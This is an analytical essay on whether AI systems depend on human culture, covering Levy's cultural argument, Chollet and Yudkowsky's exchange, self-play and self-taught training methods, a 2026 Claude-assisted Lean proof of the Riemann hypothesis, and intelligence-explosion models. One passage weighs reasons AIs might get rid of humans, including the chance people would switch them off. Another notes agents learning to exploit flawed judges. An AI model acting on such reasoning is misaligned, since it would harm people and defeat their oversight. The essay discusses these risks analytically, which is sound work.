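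Boyd and colleagues reply that the ease of copying doesn't by itself make a population better adapted. Imitators avoid the effort of finding things out, so they do well and multiply while they are rare. As they become common, more of them copy other imitators, and in a changing world their information is more often out of date. They keep multiplying until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. The population is then no better off on average than one in which everybody learns alone. Culture helps only if it improves the information itself, for example because people copy when the evidence is unclear and think for themselves when it is clear, or because they make small improvements to what they learn from others.

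The Greenland kayak keel could serve as evidence for either side, because it began with one hunter's reasoning about causes but came to work by accident after others copied him. In 1824 Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to his kayak's stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder, so that he could aim a gun without veering off course. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied it, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak steady.

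*Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on copying, and that cumulative culture also needs innovation, flexible thinking and frequent contact. In one experiment it discusses, most of a bumblebee colony's foragers learned to pull a string for food once one bee knew how, but virtually no bee discovered it alone. The evidence favours the anthropologists on how people came to live almost everywhere, but culture also needed people intelligent enough to add to it.

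### From human culture to machines

Levy applies these findings to AI. He expects machines more intelligent than people within this century, but doubts that intelligence alone would give them control over our fate. He thinks we assume it would because of a "Martian intuition", named after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by scientific ingenuity. Levy points out that human intellectual achievement has grown greatly over the last 50,000 years, while human intelligence has probably risen much less since our species appeared about 200,000 years ago. This is good evidence that intelligence was not enough, but it does not show that intelligence mattered little, since chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn engineering.

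Levy infers that greater intelligence may give a machine less power than we expect. He admits that a machine might beat us by intelligence even if that isn't how we succeeded, but he gives two reasons for doubt. First, no mind can consider everything relevant to even a small decision, such as where to have dinner, so a faster mind will still need shortcuts that sometimes mislead it. Second, some human faults are useful in groups. A scientist who looks mainly for evidence for her own theory reasons badly, but her rivals will look for evidence against it, and together they may search more thoroughly than dispassionate people would. Engineers who removed this bias from an AI might therefore make it worse at finding the truth. Both points are reasonable, but neither limits how powerful a machine could be, because it might have far better shortcuts than ours and could run a separate copy of itself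 to argue each side.

An AI could also read everything people have written. Levy accepts that this might be enough in a world that didn't change. But he argues that recorded knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so AIs would need a culture that kept developing.

This step is weaker. According to the theory Levy relies on, copying is advantageous when the environment is neither too stable nor too variable. When change is very fast, working things out afresh is better, which favours a clever individual. Levy answers that the internet helps copying keep pace, but an AI could read the same internet and also run experiments. It would need a supply of new information, and a society is only one possible source. His better point, made in a footnote, is that a library doesn't contain all of culture if part of it consists of skills that nobody can fully put into words, a problem Collins's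 laser builders had.

Levy then allows that AIs could develop a cumulative culture of their own. They might even design a better one, for example by simulating many variants of a practice and keeping the most successful. Experiments in which groups of AI agents settled on shared conventions make this more plausible. But this possibility removes most of the reassurance offered by the earlier steps of the argument, because if culture is the source of power, ours protects us only until machines develop their own.

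### Would AIs want us for our different views?

Levy hopes that such AIs would still value people for thinking differently, since groups of like-minded thinkers drift towards extremes. AIs could simulate this variety, but he says it "may be more efficient" to use the variety that already exists.

Levy gives no estimate of the costs, and keeping people may well cost more than making AIs that disagree with one another. People need food, a tolerable climate and decades of education before they can contribute to a field of research. A society of AIs could create disagreement by training its members on different data, building them to different designs or rewarding some for finding faults in the others' work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply to Chollet, describes all humans as one tiny dot in the space of possible minds. If he is right, people are not an especially rich source of variety. In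 Levy's favour, AIs might all descend from a few designs and share mistakes that none of them could see. People would then be useful as outsiders who could spot those mistakes, at least on questions they could still follow.

Human culture might not stay useful to AIs for long. Levy says it will be more useful to them if we don't fall too far behind, and he hopes their discoveries will spread to us and help us keep up. Knowledge does spread between unequal groups, but sometimes incompletely. Burke and Wills saw Aboriginal people grinding nardoo but missed that they also roasted it. In chess, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone for some years, but programs improved until the player had little or nothing to add.

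Even if people stayed useful, AIs would need only enough of them to help with their enquiries, perhaps a few thousand scholars. The benefit would also have to outweigh any reasons for getting rid of us, such as the land and energy we use or the chance that we would switch the AIs off. Levy's reason wouldn't apply to an AI with no interest in questions that human views help answer. And having a reason to value other people's knowledge doesn't guarantee acting on it, since Burke and Wills failed to do so despite having about the best reason anyone could have.

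Levy himself doesn't call his case decisive. It gives AIs some reason for restraint, but it would be rash to rely on it.

### Chollet's essay and two replies

François Chollet, who works in computing, took a similar view in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, mathematics and the rest of civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he reasoned, would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. He added that children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak, and that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or even solve its major problems. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to produce more intelligent AIs, with AIs contributing, because he thought no single person or AI could design an AI more intelligent than itself.

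Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost line by line. He argued that the failure of clever people to take over the world is weak evidence because human brains differ so slightly. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster. He also argued that human brains evolved when children always had company, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without it. The fate of feral children therefore doesn't show how much minds in general would need from others.

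Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, to show that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that our world is not a random choice from all possible worlds, because it contains patterns. He used a rule for predicting coin tosses that goes back to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

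$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule, four heads and no tails give a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. The rule's estimate soon approaches the bias of any unfair coin, whereas a rule that always gives 73% is accurate for only one bias. But Laplace's rule can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person would notice. In a world with patterns, one method can be more general than another, and the theorem doesn't imply that humans are the most general possible.

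Yudkowsky used a chess game to argue that people combine their intelligence badly. In it, the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. But an online forum is not much like a laboratory, where people specialise and build on one another's results. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players. Yudkowsky's stronger example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players without studying their games.

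Yudkowsky also kept asking why Chollet's arguments didn't equally prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. This is a good test, and several of Chollet's arguments fail it. But the research on culture makes the comparison less useful to Yudkowsky. Humans surpassed chimpanzees through better brains and cumulative culture together, so the gap doesn't show what a better brain would achieve alone.

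The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains one person's influence on history, and mentioned the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But they disagreed about whether science is accelerating. Chollet held that it advances at a steady pace however many resources it gains. He has since said, in the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that recursive self-improvement is real but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Barak thought science was accelerating because scientists use its results to get further results, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He added that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would speed up discovery. One can therefore accept nearly everything Chollet says about civilisation and still expect machines to outpace ours,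 because a machine could contain a simulated civilisation.

### Which human limits would a machine share?

All this evidence comes from one species, and researchers still disagree about what explains its evolution. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists the cultural niche as one of several rival explanations of human evolution. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, stress the fluid social life of hunter-gatherers, who move between camps and cooperate with unrelated people.

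The octopus is perhaps the closest example of an intelligent, solitary animal. Pinker calls octopuses highly intelligent, and Singh and colleagues note that the common octopus can learn from others but may meet them too rarely to have a culture. Octopuses have almost no technology. But most live only a year or two, so we can't tell how much of this is due to solitude and how much to their short lives.

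How far the human case applies to machines depends on why people needed culture. One reason is that people die, and their skills are lost unless someone else has learned them. In the New Guinean village of Langda, Singh and colleagues report, boys begin learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill. An AI can run for as long as it has a computer, and a stored copy can replace it if it fails, so it doesn't need to teach successors to preserve what it knows.

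People also remember little and communicate slowly. No one person could master everything the Inuit knew, so the Inuit divided the knowledge and passed it on by talk and demonstration. Computers can store far more information than a brain and send it across the world in seconds. Language models can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, but that is a limit of current designs. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, argue that when machines accumulate and process information outside people, people are no longer the bottleneck in the growth of knowledge.

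In Henrich's equation, if copies never fall short, α is zero and the threshold disappears, so even a population of one keeps all its skills. But exact copies don't vary either, so β is also zero and copying produces no lucky improvements. To improve, a machine that copied itself perfectly would have to reason and experiment, which is how Pinker thinks people developed much of their technology.

Other limits come more from the world than from the brain, and an AI would share them. Badly prepared manioc takes years to harm people, and a faster thinker who knew no chemistry would have to wait just as long to see the harm. Boyd and colleagues point out that a hunter may learn from a chance event that nobody else witnesses, so many observers in many places will learn more than a single observer. An AI would need many observations too, but if it controlled a thousand laboratories, it could get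 them without anything we would call a culture.

An AI outside any society would also need a way to catch its own mistakes. Any finite mind leaves some possibilities unexamined, and when it checks its own work it tends to miss what it missed before. Scientists deal with this by having rivals check their results. A lone AI might check its work with parts it had trained separately, so that they didn't all miss the same things.

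## Can a machine learn without human culture?

A machine learning a board game alone can catch its own mistakes, because bad moves lose games. This is one reason the clearest example of a machine that learned without human culture comes from chess.

### AlphaZero

For decades the best chess programs combined fast search with rules of thumb that grandmasters had helped to refine. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of how the game might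 continue, mostly along moves the network favours. The number of times each move comes up gives a second and usually better set of probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second is large when the network gave low probability to moves the search preferred. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. Each improvement in the network also improves the search.

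AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also reinvented some of human chess culture. Silver and colleagues checked the 12 openings that people played most often in an online database and found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 and played each one frequently during training.

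The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Go is the more informative case because nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for it. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that programs had to learn the game from data, at first from records of human games and later from self-play alone.

AlphaZero started with human help. DeepMind gave it the complete rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much it experimented. It also had 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. The rules helped most, because AlphaZero could use them to simulate any sequence of moves exactly and determine who had won.

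AlphaZero shows that a machine can become superhuman without human examples when it has exact rules and a reliable score, but hardly any problems outside games provide both. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. An engineer can't launch a product that many times, has no complete rulebook for how customers will respond, and may disagree with colleagues about whether the launch was a success. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas a beginner in medicine meets the same diseases as an expert. Although the training method was general, DeepMind trained a separate program for each game, so the chess program couldn't play shogi. AlphaZero doesn't show how a machine could find out the rules of the world or decide what should count as success.

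### Language models as cultural technologies

Language models, by contrast, get nearly everything they start with from people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets and bureaucracies, which compress information into a usable form. A price, for example, summarizes supply and demand so that buyers don't need to know the details. A language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the people AI companies paid to rate the model's answers.

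The second half of the argument is that large models lack abilities people have. People can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. Culture passes on the results, but without these abilities it would have nothing to pass on. Farrell and colleagues think large models only sample from patterns in what people have produced, and that more data and computing power won't turn them into agents. They expect the models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new.

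Farrell and colleagues are right about where the models' knowledge comes from, but their account of what the models can't do holds up less well now. In March 2025 it was still reasonable to describe a model mainly as a text predictor refined using human ratings. Since then developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. When the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof is valid, the model is learning from something other than what people said. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have the abilities they describe, since human brains do, but they thought existing systems were very far from it. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, still calls it a category error to see large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

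The two descriptions may be compatible. A graduate student is also a product of libraries and teachers and passes on what other people found out, but can still discover something.

### Schaul's closed system

Suppose that a machine received its culture at the start and then nothing more. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far it could get. He imagines a closed system, with no inputs or outputs, that contains a learning agent. An observer outside judges whether the agent is getting better but can't tell it so. Schaul, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the agent can master any capability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

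- **Feedback:** something inside the system tells the agent how well it is doing, in enough detail, and continues to agree with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent goes on generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity:** the agent has enough memory and computing power.

Schaul expects capacity to matter less over time if computing power keeps growing. The other two conditions are harder to meet because a closed system has nobody to correct it. If its internal judge scores persuasive essays above true ones, the agent will learn to persuade, and more practice will make the problem worse. Coverage can be too narrow even if the judge is perfect. An agent that always writes about the same few subjects gets accurate scores on those but learns nothing about other subjects.

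Schaul uses "Socratic learning" to mean self-improvement of this kind in language, where the agent's outputs become its later inputs. He compares it to a circle of philosophers who talk for thousands of years without observing the outside world. None of the language-model training methods he reviewed in 2024 gave sufficient feedback. Predicting the next word doesn't specifically reward good answers. Human ratings do, but a system that relies on them isn't closed off from people. A model trained to imitate the raters can replace them and close the system again, but an agent can learn to exploit that model's errors.

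Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many "language games", a term he takes from Wittgenstein. Each game sets rules for an exchange, such as a debate or a negotiation, and ends with a score. Scoring a narrow game reliably is much easier than scoring everything at once. But something still has to decide which games are worth playing, and Schaul concedes that an agent that invented its own games would lack a well-defined way to measure this. He also thinks a circle of philosophers would do better than one immortal philosopher talking alone, so even his closed system might contain a small society.

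The agent he describes would still depend on human culture at the start, because he pictures it beginning with something like the breadth of the internet. If he is right, an agent could receive culture once and then improve without more of it, provided it had a reliable judge.

### Absolute Zero

Anyone can check an answer about what a computer program does by running the program. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to train a language model on exercises it had set for itself. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number, the input might be 3 and the output 6. The model has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

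The same model sets the exercises and solves them. The programming language Python runs each proposed program twice, to make sure that it works and gives the same result both times, and later checks the answers. The model earns 1 for a correct answer. For setting an exercise it earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

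where r̄ is the share of its own attempts that succeed. An exercise it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. The model therefore gains most by setting problems that it can only just solve, much as self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength. Zhao and colleagues supplied one example to begin with, a program that returns whatever it receives, and report that the model could have managed without it.

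A model with 7 billion parameters trained in this way raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, even though such models had been trained on thousands of questions that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, which is surprising because all the exercises were about code.

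However, "zero data" means only that nobody supplied questions or answers for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and how much it gained depended on how good it was to begin with. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Llama model that began with much weaker scores gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human-selected questions. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can build by itself on what it learned from human material, at least for a while and at a modest level, but they did not show that it could do without that material.

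Later in 2025 Chengsong Huang and colleagues tried to remove the outside judge as well. In their method, R-Zero, one copy of a model sets mathematics questions and another answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The models improved, but the feedback failed in the way Schaul had warned about. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the accuracy of the most common answers fell from 79% to 63%.

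Mathematics also offers a closer parallel to AlphaZero. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built an agent that learned without human proofs. They gave it the axioms of a few simple fields, such as arithmetic and group theory, and it learned to make up conjectures and prove them. It improved at both, but the theorems it proved were elementary. Outside games, the systems that drew least on human culture have so far achieved the least. Part of the reason may be that developers have little incentive to use a lot of computing power to rediscover what is already in textbooks.

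### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think human data will become much less important. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has already used most of the high-quality text people can provide, and that future agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

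They also argue that culture can hold a learner back. A machine trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago would have attributed physical events to spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better than its sources, a machine would have to make predictions and see which ones fail.

But the essay is a forecast with a few examples, and those examples still involve people. In one, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, but the user would still choose the goal and say whether the advice had helped. Such an agent no longer needs people to write what it learns from, but it still needs them as part of the world it learns from. An agent that studied metals or proteins would need people less, though they would still have to provide its laboratory.

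### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In his 2024 paper, Schaul illustrated his closed system by imagining an agent alone with a program that checks proofs, such as Lean, and a collection of statements to prove. The agent would earn a point for each new proof and store useful intermediate results, until one day it reached the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem from 1859. The hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some that are easy to find. If it is true, the number of primes below any large number stays close to a known estimate.

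On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a real proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Like the proof in Schaul's story, it was written in Lean, but the system that produced it was far from closed.

Much of the mathematics in the proof came from earlier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov that settles an easier version of the hypothesis in a different setting. Alpöge wrote that the proof uses far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had earlier drawn on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

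Some of the inheritance was very recent work by an AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result from OpenAI related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each on a well-known open problem. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Claude and Alpöge were thus working within a research community that was publishing new results, even if some came from machines.

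The proof also builds on Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean that people have built over years. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining steps of a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, a result from 1896 about how common primes are. Later researchers can reuse every definition and intermediate result they wrote. Mathlib even contained the question itself, a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis added by a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.

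In a passage that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to take on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might be useful. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude surprised him dozens of times. In one example he gives for fellow mathematicians, the argument needed a chain of certain constructions, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

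Claude also contributed volume, as the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Five days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that months of expert guidance were critical. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, is less sure in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Alpöge has been unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but Persiflage doesn't know how much of this reflects Alpöge's skill and how much his access to better models and more computing power, and guesses that it is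 some of both. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same computing power without Alpöge, or with a less expert partner. Marcus is right that the AI did not work alone, but one success with expert guidance can't show whether it could have succeeded without it.

The proof also partly fits Farrell and colleagues' view. They expected large models to help people find unprecedented connections between fields, and this proof carries an old argument into a new setting. But no summary of existing texts contained the proof, and mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for over 160 years. A system that is reliable only where its training data are plentiful should not have been much help. Lean probably made the difference, because it rejects a wrong step however plausible it sounds and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects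 the methods to make AI very good at whatever one can definitely test, including AI research.

### Who certified it

The day after the announcement, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof, as described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof that, given standard set theory, they can't accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files, run on computers at the University of Waterloo,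 found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Programs did nearly all the checking, so an isolated machine with copies of them could have done the same. The machine would have had more trouble replacing the people who made sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker can't do that, because it takes the statement as given. But people had finished that work before Alpöge began, and it doesn't have to be repeated.

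People are taking longer to understand the proof, which was correct before anyone understood all of it. Rubinstein wrote a draft guide with the help of three AI systems. Within two days of the announcement, it had reached 265 pages but still left thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language.

### What a machine would have to go on receiving

The help that went into the proof was of different kinds, and a machine cut off from people would not lose all of it.

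| What the proof used | Where it came from | If contact with people had ended beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Older mathematics | Generations of mathematicians | Still available from a stored copy |
| The results of October 2026 | OpenAI's AI | Missing, unless the machine found them itself |
| Lean and Mathlib | Developers and volunteers | Still available, but with nobody adding to them |
| The choice of problem | Riemann and his successors | Still available, as there is a long list of open problems |
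| The choice of approach | Mainly Alpöge | Missing, unless the machine could choose well itself |
| Checking | Programs, on a statement that experts had vetted | Mostly still available |

A machine needs to receive most of these only once. In mathematics they also stay valid, since a theorem from 1859 is still true. Levy's point about outdated culture therefore has little force there, though it has more in medicine or economics, where the facts change.

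If AI continues to depend on people for anything, it will most likely be for choosing which approach to try. Alpöge's sense of what to try came from years among other mathematicians, and he may not be able to put all of it into words, just as Collins's laser builders could not explain why they mounted the capacitor upside down. If this kind of judgement exists only in people, an AI will need them whenever it starts on something new. But Alpöge made his suggestions to Claude in writing, and developers can train later models on records of what he suggested and when. Each collaboration could then slightly reduce the new help that AI needs, because later models would have learned from the help already given.

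Researchers could measure how much a model still depends on human culture after training. They could train it on everything up to a certain date, cut it off from all later work, and compare its rate of discovery with that of a model that can read new papers and talk to mathematicians. If the isolated model soon fell behind and stayed behind, that would show that it, at least, still depended on human culture.

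## Could an AI improve itself until it no longer needed society?

An AI cut off from people could go on making discoveries using the knowledge it already had. It might do better if it also researched AI, because each improved version could then look for the next improvement. I. J. Good expected this to turn into an intelligence explosion. If the explosion went far enough, the AI might learn to supply everything it now gets from people, and so become independent in growth. That takes two steps, from self-improvement to very high intelligence and then from high intelligence to independence, and most of the literature is about the first.

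### Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as a set of premises in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. People will eventually build AI.
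2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Each premise assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how people make the first AI. Engineers who built it by machine learning could probably improve the learning method and get a better AI. Not every method can be improved this way. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers remarks, having better sex wouldn't produce more intelligent children.

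Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the hundredth successor is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

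Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when discoveries were easiest to make. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies are fair. Turing also had decades of mathematical logic to build on, so the example is weak evidence about what an intelligence could do alone.

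Bostrom's 2014 book treats the speed of the process as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people, and later because the AI would do much of the work. He expected recalcitrance to stay low or fall, partly because a new AI could quickly read the whole internet or move to more hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the book, he concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though it might take decades or longer. One reader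 objected that developers would have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Language models have since supported this objection, because they were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research.

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The reading group's guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary project is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, employees who spent 0.5% of their working time on searches would save 0.05% of their working time, so Google's next improvement would arrive barely sooner. AI research is a better candidate, because an AI can do the research itself. But even after the crossover, the project may still get some of what it uses from outside.

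### A simple model

How much recalcitrance matters is easiest to see in an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k I^{p}$$

Here, I is intelligence, k sets the overall speed, and p measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If effort rises in proportion to I, then p is 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, 0 when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I (because the two cancel), and 2 when recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

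Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. With p = 0.5, I reaches about 12 after five years, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p = 1, growth is exponential and I reaches about 148 over the same period. With p = 2, I reaches 10 after about eleven months and 100 about a month later, then becomes infinite at the end of the first year. Nothing real can become infinite, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth.

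In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance falls as 1/I and people supply part of the effort. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He justifies the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. This removes Bostrom's evidence for p = 2, but it doesn't establish what p is for AI research.

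Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom doesn't consider the case where recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, rises with the AI's intelligence. If it rises in proportion, as it might once the AI has made the easy discoveries, intelligence eventually grows at a steady rate. Benthall accepts that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

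The model also has a measurement problem, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Exponential growth in I is the same as steady growth in the logarithm of I. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other. He suggests replacing intelligence with a more specific ability that can amplify itself, such as programming. That leaves open which other abilities would grow along with it, since a machine might become a superb programmer without learning how to run a copper mine.

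### When something has to come from outside

So far intelligence has been the only input. Suppose that AI research also uses chips or experiments that only an outside economy can supply, and that nothing can replace them. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \min(k I^{p},\ C)$$

where C is the fastest growth that the outside supply allows. If that is 10 units a year, the three cases come out as follows.

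| p | I after five years, no outside limit | I after five years, limit of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 12 | About 12 |
| 1 | About 148 | About 37 |
| 2 | Infinite after one year | About 46 |

With p = 2, growth reaches the limit after about eight months, when I is only about 3, and is steady from then on. Without the limit, this machine's intelligence would have exploded, but with it the machine ends up only a little ahead of the one with p = 1. If the economy expanded its supply by 30% a year, the intelligence of both machines would eventually grow at about the same rate. If the supply stopped, both would stop improving, however intelligent they were.

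In practice, one input can often partly replace another. Economists measure how easily it does so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model where research uses computing power and thinking in equal shares, a millionfold increase in thinking with no change in computing power speeds up research by a factor of just under 2 if σ is 0.5, 1,000 if σ is 1, and about 250,000 if σ is 2. When σ is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, more thinking cannot speed up research beyond a certain limit.

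*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies, based on limited data. In its baseline model, computing power and researchers' labour can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. But computing power may still be a bottleneck if researchers can't learn enough from small experiments and need ones as large as the biggest models. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the models could each be a bottleneck, depending on how hard each is to replace. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves, so the need for people would hold the process back only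 temporarily. That model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

Predictions of how fast AI could improve itself can easily overlook outside inputs such as factories, as a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996, and that Chalmers discusses, shows. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AIs are the designers, they think faster on each new generation of chips, so speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and becomes infinite after a total of four years. This works only if the factories speed up along with the designers. If each generation took six months to manufacture, a thousandfold increase in speed would take about nine years instead of just under four, and speed could never double more often than every six months. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate.

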